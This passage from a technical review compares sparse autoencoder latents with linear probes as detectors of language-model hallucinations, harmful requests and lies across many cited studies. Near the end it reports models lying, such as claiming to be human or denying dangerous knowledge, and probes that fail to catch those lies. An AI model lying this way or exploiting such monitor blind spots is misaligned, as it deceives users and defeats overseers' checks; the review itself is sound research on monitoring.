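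They also fitted classifiers to predict wrong answers from as many as 1,000 latents at a time. Accuracy depended heavily on which tokens the latents came from. Latents from the question alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. Latents from the answer options gave 0.66, and latents from the last token of the prompt gave 0.72. When the model wrote out some reasoning, latents from that text gave 0.74.

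The dataset affected accuracy even more. At the last token of the prompt, the mean AUROC was 0.87 on HaluEval, where the prompt includes a passage that supports the right answer, but only 0.63 on FEVER, where Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out the evidence. A score of 0.9 on HaluEval is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would do on questions the model has to answer from memory.

### Competing latents

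*Ghost Tracks*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, describes GhostTrack, a detector that links latents across layers to follow how candidate meanings strengthen and weaken as the model processes a text. One latent tends to dominate when the output is factual, whereas several become active, with none clearly strongest, when it is hallucinated. The detector's most useful measures are the entropy of the latents' activity (how evenly it is spread) and the margin by which the strongest latent leads.

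The AUROC on HaluEval's question-answering set was 0.903 for Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, but only 0.722 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.650 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A general mechanism behind hallucination should show up more consistently across models. The abstract gives no score for a linear probe, and the simple first-layer attention measure described earlier did about as well as the best of these results on the same benchmark, though with larger models.

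### A matched comparison from speech recognition

Few studies of these detectors also train a linear probe on the same examples. Vicentino does, but compares it with only a single latent. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison with the full set of latents. It studies Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI that sometimes writes fluent sentences when the recording contains only noise.

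One study of the speech recognition model Whisper fitted the same kind of logistic regression to raw activations and to SAE latents, using about 62,000 recordings without speech for training and 27,000 for testing. The SAEs have 6,144 latents for the small version of Whisper and 10,240 for the large one, with 50 active at a time. A recording counted as a hallucination if it got past Whisper's built-in filter for silence and noise, so the labels come from the model's own confidence scores, not from people who checked the transcripts.

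| Model | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

These AUROCs are averages over all layers of Whisper's encoder. The raw activations score slightly higher for one model and the latents for the other. Between 50 and 100 latents were enough to reach nearly the full score, so the signal is again concentrated in a small number of the dictionary's dimensions.

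The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Aparin and colleagues averaged the raw activations over the whole recording but each latent only over the moments when it was active. The result for the large model also needs checking. Its raw-activation scores are identical on all five test sets whether the training data was the full collection or just one part of it, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If one set of scores was copied by mistake, the latents' lead of 0.03 may not be real.

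## Do SAE latents beat linear probes when both get equal effort?

SAE latents usually don't beat linear probes when both get the same examples and similar tuning, and the near tie on Whisper is fairly typical of such comparisons. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on many classification tasks, SAE probes usually scored lower, though only by about 0.01 to 0.02 AUROC on average. Few of those tasks concern truth, so the results are indirect evidence about hallucination detectors.

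### Adding SAE probes to a toolbox

The collection has 113 tasks, each a yes/no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good standard classifiers. Their five standard methods all used Gemma-2-9B's raw activations at the last token: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They then added six SAE probes, which used 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of three sizes.

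For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training), then measured that method on separate test examples so the selection didn't inflate the scores. They did this once with the five standard methods and once with all eleven.

The procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. If all eleven methods had been equally good, it would have picked an SAE probe on about 60 tasks by chance. Average test performance also fell slightly when SAE probes were available.

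Adding an SAE probe as an option can hurt performance because validation scores are noisy. With 1,024 labelled examples, a fifth of them used for validation, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02. Suppose the linear probe's true AUROC on a task is 0.90 and the SAE probe's is 0.88. Their validation scores could easily be 0.89 and 0.90, and picking the SAE probe would then lower the true AUROC by 0.02.

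Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to have an advantage only when clean data was scarce, because a classifier then has too little information to find a good direction among thousands of dimensions, and a ready-made list of concepts might help. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different collection.

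The test with very few examples is slightly unfair to SAE probes. With so few examples to classify, most methods get a perfect validation score, and ties were always broken in favor of an SAE probe, regardless of its quality. But SAE probes also had lower average scores than logistic regression when the two were compared directly, without any selection step.

### When the inputs change

The remaining hard condition is a change in the inputs between training and testing, which Kantamneni and colleagues studied on eight tasks. Two of these, on grammar and logical entailment, had existing harder versions. For three others, they translated the texts, and for the last three they altered the form of people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probe.

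One of the translated tasks is to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent does this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French sentences its AUROC is only 0.64, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. The latent does respond to living rooms, but only in the form they took in the training data, which is a different failure from learning an accidental cue.

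Kantamneni and colleagues tested which kind of failure was more common by having one language model describe the top eight latents for each of three tasks and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on the changed inputs by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and didn't help on the third. These gains are small compared with the drop in the probes' AUROC, so accidental cues were probably a minor part of the problem. The ranking was also imperfect. For "living room", the ranking model put a latent for laboratory equipment last, even though it had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.65.

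None of the eight tasks is about truth, and the SAE was probably not the best available. Kantamneni and colleagues chose it for this test because its latents had published descriptions, although they had found that SAEs with more active latents gave better probes.

### How pooling produced an apparent win

All these results use only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for max-pooled SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested max pooling too. In a random sample of tasks, SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks using the last token and on 19.6% using max pooling.

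This comparison gives the SAE probe the whole text and the linear probe a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the linear probe use all the tokens too, with learned attention weights, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Most of the dictionary's apparent benefit came from reading more tokens.

These percentages match only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 tasks, but their table of scores lists 46. Counting wins also treats a loss of 0.001 AUROC the same as a loss of 0.1, so the table below averages the AUROCs for all 46 tasks. The SAE here has an L0 of 408, and its probes use 128 latents.

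| Detector | Tokens | Average of 46 tasks | PIQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Last | 0.934 | 0.885 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | All, by attention | 0.940 | 0.903 | 0.697 |
| SAE probe | Last | 0.919 | 0.854 | 0.708 |
| SAE probe | All, by max pooling | 0.924 | 0.790 | 0.697 |

On average, the SAE probe scores 0.015 lower than the linear probe when both use the last token and 0.016 lower when both use all tokens. Someone who wants latents for other reasons, such as being able to inspect them, might accept this gap.

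The last two columns come closest to hallucination detection. They are true/false versions of PIQA, which tests knowledge of how everyday objects behave, and CommonsenseQA 2.0. The full collection also has true/false sets made from TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, but the table has no scores for them. In the SciQ set, the model reads a question with an answer attached, for instance that binary fission is an example of "asexual" production, and the probe classifies the answer as right or wrong.

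The linear probe is clearly better on PIQA. CommonsenseQA 2.0 is the only task in the table where a last-token SAE probe beats the last-token linear probe by more than rounding error, but the lead of 0.013 could easily be chance, and all four detectors do badly on this task. Two tasks with supplied answers are weak evidence about detecting truth, but these results don't suggest that latents are especially suited to it.

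Max pooling lowered the SAE probe's AUROC on PIQA from 0.854 to 0.790, but raised it on a hate speech task from 0.674 to 0.788. The drop on PIQA makes sense if the label depends on how the answer fits the question, which the model can represent only after reading both. In that case, max pooling mostly adds latents that fired on the question and carry little information about the answer. In the hate speech task, a single word anywhere in the text can determine the label. An invented date in a long answer is more like the hate speech case, which may be why max pooling helped RAGLens.

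### Detecting harmful requests

At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues ran a smaller but more detailed test on a task where they thought SAEs might outperform linear probes. The task was to detect harmful user requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with changes of wording that the training data didn't contain.

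The linear probe was almost perfect on both the familiar and the shifted data. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they did well on new requests of the familiar kind, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite.

The SAE may have trailed the linear probe because its training data didn't include the chat model's own conversations. Fine-tuning the SAE on such conversations closed about half of the gap. Training a new SAE on them from scratch gave no further improvement, and neither did adding the probe's training requests to the SAE's training data.

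Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. This probe can use any direction in x̂, rather than only a few latents. On the shifted data, it did worse than a probe on x, so the SAE must have lost something useful. Some of the gap between SAE latents and linear probes therefore comes from the dictionary itself, and choosing latents better wouldn't close that part.

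The linear probe was almost perfect on this task, so latents could not have done much better. The probe may also have done well partly because the team had used latents to find and remove accidental cues such as the question marks.

Harmful intent is also very different from falsehood, because a request's wording usually shows its purpose, while an invented date looks just like a real one. Deceptive behaviour by a model is closer to falsehood, and Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes detect it better than SAE probes do.

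The DeepMind team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority after this and other negative results, though they kept SAEs as a tool for exploring models and data.

### Studies that favour latents

Bricken and colleagues' most impressive result is on translated data. They trained bioweapons classifiers on prompts written by a language model, then tested them on similar prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64. The classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96 and the one on raw activations had 0.90, a larger difference than on the untranslated prompts. On prompts written by people, however, the classifier on raw activations did slightly better.

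This seems to contradict the "living room" result. Perhaps a model represents a subject such as dangerous pathogens similarly in every language, while "living room" is a particular English phrase. The SAE also had the advantage of extra biology text, which the linear probe lacked. The linear probe was a weak baseline because it used max pooling, which works poorly on raw activations, instead of learned attention weights.

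Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also report that SAE probes beat linear ones on safety-related datasets. They pooled the latents over all tokens, used the whole dictionary instead of selecting a few latents, and set each latent's value to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. Their linear probes used only one token, so the pooling problem applies here too. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same thresholding on their own pooled probes, the results got worse.

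Of the studies that favor SAEs, the closest to hallucination detection comes from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared probes on a version of GPT-4o across three tasks: separating the model's right and wrong answers to SimpleQA questions, moderating content, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They conclude that max-pooled SAE probes outperform probes on raw activations.

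Tillman and Mossing took more care over the linear probe than the earlier positive studies did, tuning its L2 penalty and trying several layers. But the probe used either the last token or the highest value of each entry across tokens, so an attention-pooled probe might have matched the SAE. The SAE also required far more resources than most researchers have, with about 500,000 latents and 144 billion tokens of training text.

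Max-pooled pre-activations worked as well as the latents, so the threshold that makes latents sparse contributed nothing to the gain. RAGLens gave a similar result. A linear classifier on pre-activations from a single token is just a linear probe, but with max-pooling it no longer is, because each pre-activation can take its maximum from a different token. The advantage may therefore come from tracking about a thousand directions separately across the text. An SAE is one way to get such directions, but neither study shows that it is the best way.

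Tillman and Mossing's SimpleQA data also limits what can be concluded about errors from the result. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong, which removes lucky guesses and makes the labels cleaner. But every answer to a given question then has the same label, so a detector could in principle get a perfect score by predicting from the question alone whether GPT-4o can answer it. A dataset with both right and wrong answers to the same question would test whether a detector can identify the errors themselves.

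If the budget allows it, their first recommendation is what they call prompted probing, rather than an SAE. This means adding a question about the text, such as whether it contains violence, running the model on both together, and fitting a linear probe to the resulting activations. Prompted probing needs fewer labelled examples than the other probes and generalises well, but requires an extra run of the model.

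### Do the negative tests treat SAEs fairly?

Kantamneni and colleagues ran nearly all their comparisons at one layer of each model, which they chose because the standard methods did best there. This probably favours the linear probe. For example, a single latent might capture a concept at layer 12, but by layer 20 the concept might be spread over 300 weakly related latents. A linear probe at layer 20 can combine all the weak signals, while an SAE probe with 16 latents can't. A fairer test would use validation scores to select a layer for each method separately. It's unclear how much this would change the results, though SAE probes with 128 latents should be less affected.

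Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, raised a broader objection in response to the DeepMind results. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a probe on a few latents might not generalise much better than a linear probe. On this view, such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, rather than measuring the quality of the SAE.

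The DeepMind team replied that they would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had come close to the linear probe. They thought the size of the gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, or that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept.

The linear probe is the better classifier whoever is right, so the disagreement matters little for choosing a hallucination detector. It matters more for predicting whether better SAEs would improve detection, because if Marks is right, even a perfect dictionary might not help.

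Marks thinks a fair test would instead let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this, in which a language model decided which latents were irrelevant and should be dropped. Dropping them helped a little on two of three tasks.

### Have newer SAEs changed the result?

Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to compare eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that broad concepts keep their own latents, which is meant to reduce feature absorption. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation between tasks.

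Researchers have mostly tried to improve how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations for a given number of active latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, cites results from the SAEBench benchmark showing that such improvements don't reliably make latents better at detecting concepts. The paper also identifies a serious flaw in how reconstruction is measured.

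In many models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, between 70% and 99.9% of all the variation in the activations lies along a single direction as a result. Let w be that direction's share of the variation. The fraction of variation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is then

total error = w × (error along the direction) + (1 − w) × (error everywhere else)

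SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, and in Qwen-2.5-7B that direction holds about 99.9% of the variation (w ≈ 0.999). The SAEs therefore explain 99.96% of the total variation even though they miss 33% of the variation outside that direction. Some of what they miss could be information that a detector needs.

The paper's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduces the error in the rest of the activation by up to a third. It also makes the SAE's most important latents more reproducible. In the affected models, 4% to 40% of the top 50 latents reappeared when training started from a different random state, compared with 73% to nearly 100% after the remedy.

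With 20 latents, none of this changed the average accuracy over four classification tasks by even one percentage point in any model. The tasks were sorting news by topic and recognising sentiment or emotion. These are easier than judging truth, so hallucination detection could still improve slightly.

The flaw also can't explain the earlier negative results. According to the paper, it barely affects Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two SAE collections that Kantamneni and colleagues used for their main comparisons.

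Whitening, a related change, may be more promising for detectors. It rescales activations before SAE training so that they vary equally in every direction. The massive-activations paper cites Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found that whitening improves sparse probes even though reconstruction gets worse. It might help an SAE capture a faint signal about truth, because training on ordinary activations puts little weight on reconstructing low-variance directions. But the finding compares one SAE with another, so it doesn't establish that whitened SAEs beat linear probes.

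### Neurons as an alternative to latents

Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block with intermediate values called neurons. The block applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to be interpretable than individual entries of the residual stream. Using neurons also requires no dictionary training and introduces no reconstruction error. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in which SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating different geographic facts in GPT-2.

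*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested neurons as hallucination detectors on medical questions, using three medical language models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The detector is a logistic regression on the neurons of one layer at the last token of the prompt, so it estimates the risk of a wrong answer before the model writes anything. With selected neurons from the best layer, the AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

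Probes on the neurons that best separated right and wrong answers beat probes on random neurons only when they used fewer than about 50 neurons. With 300, the two did equally well. For Llama, the best neuron probe had an AUROC of 0.863, 500 random neurons gave 0.859, and all the neurons in the layer gave only 0.815. This last result is probably due to overfitting, since a probe with access to every neuron could ignore the unhelpful ones. A stronger L2 penalty might remove the drop.

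A small set of neurons that predicts hallucinations well may be one of many that would work. The H-Neurons study by Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict hallucinations, which suggests a small, specialised group. But a model the size of Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 such neurons, so 0.1% is around 350. Vankadaru and colleagues needed roughly that many random neurons from a single layer to match carefully selected ones.

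Neurons are thus easy to obtain as inputs for a detector, but several hundred interchangeable ones are hard to interpret, and ease of interpretation is the main reason to prefer a sparse basis. Vankadaru and colleagues didn't test SAE latents or a residual stream probe on the same questions, so it is unknown whether neurons are more accurate than either.

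## Do the detectors work on data they were not trained on?

The detectors sometimes work on data they were not trained on, but neither kind does so reliably. None of the transfer tests below shows that SAE latents transfer better than a linear probe. Chen and colleagues argue that latents transfer better to a new domain than raw activations do, but on harmful requests the linear probe transferred better. For unfaithful answers, the two most detailed sets of transfer results contradict each other. Dubanowska and colleagues found that linear probes and SAE classifiers both fall to chance on a new dataset, while Xiong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83 for RAGLens on a task absent from its training data.

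### Recognising the task instead of the error

RAGTruth mixes three tasks with different error rates. The test set for Llama-2-7B has 150 answers per task, and hallucinations appear in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the answers to questions, and 51 of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that ignores the answer and flags every data-to-text item and nothing else. The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 faithful ones (12%), which gives an AUROC of (0.54 + 0.88)/2, or 0.71.

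Published detectors scored only slightly higher than this rule. SAPLMA scored 0.704, a probe that predicts semantic entropy scored 0.714, and the better of two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.746. On Llama-2-13B, whose error rates differ even more between tasks, the rule scored 0.809 and the best detector scored 0.824.

A detector can easily learn the same rule without anyone noticing. The data-to-text prompts contain business records in JSON, a format full of brackets and quotation marks. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise those prompts from the last token's activations, and it made no mistakes.

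ReDeEP's per-task results suggest that it relies on the task. Of the 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs of a hallucinated and a faithful answer, 73% are mixed, meaning that the two answers come from different tasks. ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text. These figures and its overall score imply that it orders about 55% of the same-task pairs and about 80% of the mixed pairs correctly. The rule orders 79% of the mixed pairs correctly, counting ties as half, so ReDeEP is almost no better than the rule on mixed pairs and close to chance on same-task pairs.

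Differences between tasks can't fully explain RAGLens's performance, since it scores 0.82 to 0.88 within single tasks. But its large lead over ReDeEP is less impressive if ReDeEP mostly detects JSON rather than hallucinations.

### The same classifiers within a task and on SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained their own detectors on Llama-2-7B. The linear probe is a logistic regression on the last token. The SAE classifier uses latents from one of layers 12 to 15, either at the last token or with max pooling. For the SQuAD rows, the model answered questions about a supplied passage, and Llama-3-70B judged its answers against the reference answers.

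| Test set | Trained on | Linear probe | SAE classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, question answering | RAGTruth | 0.690 | 0.711 |
| RAGTruth, summaries | RAGTruth | 0.638 | 0.618 |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | RAGTruth | 0.656 | 0.639 |
| RAGTruth, all tasks | RAGTruth | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 0.686 | 0.668 |
| SQuAD | RAGTruth | 0.514 | 0.485 |

With 150 answers per task, each single-task score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the 0.02 differences between the two methods are within sampling error. The linear probe has a clear lead only when the tasks are mixed, and there it may just be better at recognising which task an answer comes from.

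Neither detector did better than guessing on SQuAD (last row), even though SQuAD closely resembles RAGTruth's question-answering task, which also asks for an answer based on a short passage. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth also gave scores near 0.5. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that detectors of this kind pick up cues specific to a task or dataset.

### A chance score can come from a bad cut-off

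The paper labels these scores as AUC, but they appear to be something else. The SAE classifier's precision and recall on question answering (0.5325 and 0.7885) mean that it caught 41 of the 52 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 36 of the 98 faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

(41/52 + 62/98)/2 = 0.7106

which matches the reported AUC to four decimal places. The same calculation reproduces its scores on the other two tasks, on all tasks together and on SQuAD. For the linear probe, the reported AUC on question answering and summaries equals its average recall over the two classes, which is balanced accuracy again. Dubanowska and colleagues seem to have computed the AUC from yes/no predictions instead of graded scores.

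Balanced accuracy is usually lower than AUROC. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, with the cut-off halfway between them, a balanced accuracy of 0.71 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78. The scores given for ReDeEP and SAPLMA can't come from yes/no predictions, so the paper judges them by a more generous measure than it uses for its own probes. Its conclusion that simple linear probes match the published detectors is probably too cautious.

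The effect on the transfer results is more serious. Suppose a detector scores two hallucinated answers 0.9 and 0.8, and two faithful ones 0.7 and 0.6. Its AUROC is 1.0 because both hallucinated answers score higher than both faithful ones. But with a cut-off of 0.5 it flags all four, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

When Dubanowska and colleagues trained the SAE classifier on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another, it flagged every answer in five of the six combinations and all but one answer in the sixth. It also flagged every answer when trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth. The cut-off didn't transfer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the detector as it stands. We can't tell from these results whether the ranking transferred. If it did, a few labelled examples from the new task would be enough to set a better cut-off.

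The failure from RAGTruth to SQuAD is harder to explain away, at least for the latents. On SQuAD, the SAE classifier flagged 76 of 143 wrong answers and 81 of 144 right ones. Since it flagged about half of all answers, a useful ranking should have led it to flag more of the wrong ones than the right ones. The linear probe's score of 0.514 is less informative because its F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.33, which is what a detector gets on a balanced test set by giving every answer the same label.

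The linear probe's results between RAGTruth tasks are also hard to interpret, because the version tested scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on and so had little to transfer. SAPLMA, which does have graded scores, ranged from 0.46 to 0.65 between tasks, so some of its ranking ability may have carried over.

### Finding latents for unanswerable questions

Heindrich and colleagues studied transfer on a different target, whether a question can be answered. They trained on 2,000 SQuAD questions, half of them unanswerable, using the last token's activations in the chat version of Gemma 2. At layer 31, the best single latents reached about 0.8 accuracy and linear probes about 0.9.

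They then tested both on four other datasets. IDK has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD, such as where an arrest took place when the passage mentions only that it happened. BoolQ has yes/no questions. The other two are less like SQuAD. In one, the model must complete an equation, and in the unanswerable cases the equation contains a variable with no given value. In the other, the prompt is a question about the age of either a famous actor or someone whose name is a random combination of common names.

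The results were mixed for both methods. Several latents and the linear probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the linear probe on IDK, and a few did fairly well on celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. Nearly all results were worse at layer 20.

Part of the problem was how the latents were chosen. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with an accuracy above 0.8. This isn't just luck from searching 131,072 latents, because on the 600 celebrity prompts the best of that many uninformative latents would reach only about 0.6. But at layer 20, the latents that worked on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities were not the ones that had looked best on SQuAD.

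The separate searches may have found several narrow latents that have only a label in common. A latent for famous names would be enough for the celebrity prompts, and one for undefined variables would be enough for the equations. So the SAE may not contain a general latent for "this question has no answer" that the search missed.

If a general latent exists, searching on SQuAD alone is a poor way to find it. Suppose latent A has an accuracy of 0.82 on SQuAD and 0.55 elsewhere, while latent B has 0.78 on SQuAD and 0.75 elsewhere. A search on SQuAD would pick A. Ranking latents by their worst score across domains, as Ferrando and colleagues did across entity types, would pick B. Nourbakhsh and colleagues similarly kept only latents that had evidence from at least two datasets and mostly predicted errors in the same direction. Both rules need labelled data from several domains, which could also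 be used to train a linear probe.

Heindrich and colleagues built groups of up to five latents by combining each of the 50 best groups of each size with each of the 500 best single latents. Larger groups did better on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they were no better than the best single latent. The search used only SQuAD labels, so it could not favor latents that also help on other datasets.

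Heindrich and colleagues trained linear probes on ten different samples of SQuAD questions, and the probes' accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot between samples. Many directions separate the classes in SQuAD about equally well, and small differences in the sample determine which one the probe finds. A single run can therefore greatly overstate or understate how well a linear probe usually transfers to other datasets.

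The main results use pre-activations, so the one-latent detectors are also linear probes, and sparsity can't be what distinguishes the two methods here. Each detector's direction comes from the SAE, and the SQuAD labels are used only to choose among the candidate latents and to set a scale and an offset.

### What RAGLens carried over

Xiong and colleagues tested transfer with the full RAGLens detector. The table gives AUROCs for the version built on Llama-2-7B.

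| Trained on | Summaries | Question answering | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.644 |
| Question answering | 0.708 | 0.884 | 0.661 |
| Data-to-text | 0.539 | 0.662 | 0.845 |

Some tasks are easier than others, so each score is best compared with the top score in its column. A detector trained on summaries scores only 0.06 lower on question answering than one trained on question answering. A detector trained on data-to-text scores 0.28 lower on summaries than one trained on summaries, and is barely better than guessing. Summaries and answers to questions are both based on ordinary prose, which may be why detectors transfer best between them.

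Transfer between datasets was just as uneven:

| Trained on | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth comes within about 0.03 of the best score on both of the other datasets, but the one trained on AggreFact fails on RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to RAGTruth's diversity, since it covers three tasks and the others only one. Diversity can't be the whole explanation, because the detector trained on TofuEval, which also covers one task, still scores 0.775 on RAGTruth. AggreFact's summaries come from older models such as T5 and BART, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

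The pattern was much the same on the larger Llama-2-13B. Detectors trained on summaries and tested on question answering scored 0.833, those trained on data-to-text and tested on summaries scored 0.565, and those trained on AggreFact and tested on RAGTruth scored 0.467.

The only baseline in these tests is the same model, prompted to reason in writing about whether the answer is faithful. It scores between 0.48 and 0.57, so it is very easy to beat. The results show that some signal transfers, but not that the latents are the reason, because the tests don't include a linear probe trained on the same answers.

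### Why the two sets of results disagree

Both studies use Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth and apparently the same public collection of SAEs, so the dictionary is unlikely to be why their results differ. The scoring explains part of the disagreement. Dubanowska and colleagues' SAE classifier gets 0.5 for transfer between tasks because it flags everything, while Xiong and colleagues report AUROCs, which don't depend on a cut-off, so both sets of numbers could be right.

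Several other differences could matter, and Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) measure some of them for linear probes in *Grounding Probes*. Like O'Neill and colleagues, they use a separate observer model. They average the observer's residual stream over the answer's tokens and fit a logistic regression to the result. On RAGTruth, this reaches an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 with four different observers.

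**Pooling** had a large effect. Averaging over the answer beat the best single-token version by 0.10 to 0.12. Dubanowska and colleagues' linear probe used only the last token, which probably lowered its score considerably even without a change of dataset. Their max-pooled SAE classifier took each latent's maximum over the prompt as well as the answer, whereas RAGLens pools only over the answer. When the prompt is included, switching from news articles to JSON changes many of the classifier's inputs at once, whether or not the answer is faithful. This could push every score past the cut-off, but nobody has tested it.

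**Regularisation** mattered almost as much. With the default L2 penalty and all dimensions, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. Choosing the penalty using the training data raised the test scores to between 0.886 and 0.900. Poor tuning can therefore lower a probe's score by up to 0.1 even on the kind of data it was trained on.

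The effect of **the amount of training data** is harder to judge, because none of these studies varies it while keeping everything else the same. RAGTruth has 15,090 training answers from six models, about 2,500 from each. Dubanowska and colleagues appear to have trained on one model's answers at a time, and Xiong and colleagues on all six models' answers for their transfer tests. A small training set might explain why *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found nearly all of 22 detectors close to chance on RAGTruth. It used only 400 answers for training and 100 for testing, and the small test set also gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.06. But RAGLens reached 0.876 on Dolly after training on perhaps 50 answers.

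**Mixing answers from several models** creates another shortcut, very similar to the one with tasks. In the RAGTruth test set, 9.3% of GPT-4's answers contain a hallucination, compared with 55.8% of Mistral-7B's. The rates that Rathmayr and colleagues give for all six models imply an AUROC of 0.72 for a detector that ranks answers only by which model wrote them.

This shortcut could also look like transfer. A detector that had learned only each model's error rate on summaries would score about 0.70 on question answering, because mostly the same models do badly on both. That accounts for a good part of RAGLens's 0.825. But a detector of this kind would also score about 0.72 when trained on data-to-text and tested on summaries, and 0.83 in the other direction, whereas RAGLens scored only 0.54 and 0.64. Either RAGLens doesn't rely much on recognising the model, or it recognises models by habits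 that differ between tasks.

Rathmayr and colleagues' results suggest how much mixing different models' answers raises the score. Their probe's AUROC was 0.894 on all answers together but averaged 0.857 when they scored each model's answers separately. RAGLens shows a similar gap, scoring 0.881 in the transfer test and 0.841 on Llama-2-7B's answers alone.

The known effects of scoring, pooling, tuning and mixed models could probably explain why Dubanowska and colleagues' detectors do worse within a task. It is still unclear whether they also explain the failures on new data, because none of the ablations measures transfer. A fairly simple experiment would settle this by training RAGLens and a pooled, tuned linear probe on one model's answers to one task, testing both on another task, and computing the AUROCs from graded scores.

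Rathmayr and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison without transfer. On the 450 test answers from Llama-2-7B, their linear probe scored 0.842 and RAGLens scored 0.841. On those from Llama-2-13B, the probe scored 0.916 and RAGLens scored 0.896. The comparison isn't matched, because the linear probe used a newer observer, Qwen2.5-14B, and trained on answers from all six models. Still, the results leave little reason to think that RAGLens's accuracy depends on latents.

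### Transfer tests from 2026

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes on a mixture of lies and honest answers, then tested them on four kinds of lie from a separate benchmark. On Gemma-2-27B, SAE latents and raw activations performed similarly. The paper studied lying, where a model contradicts something it knows, so the results are only indirect evidence about hallucinations.

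Although the two methods tied, both may still fail on new data, as results for linear probes on another model suggest. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the linear probe's AUROC averaged 0.47 over the four kinds of lie and two layers. It reached 0.84 when the model lied about itself, for instance by claiming to be human, but only 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. That is far below chance, meaning the probe usually ranked these lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on the same kind of lie, using the model's activations after a follow-up question, scored about 0.95, so those activations did contain some information about the lies.

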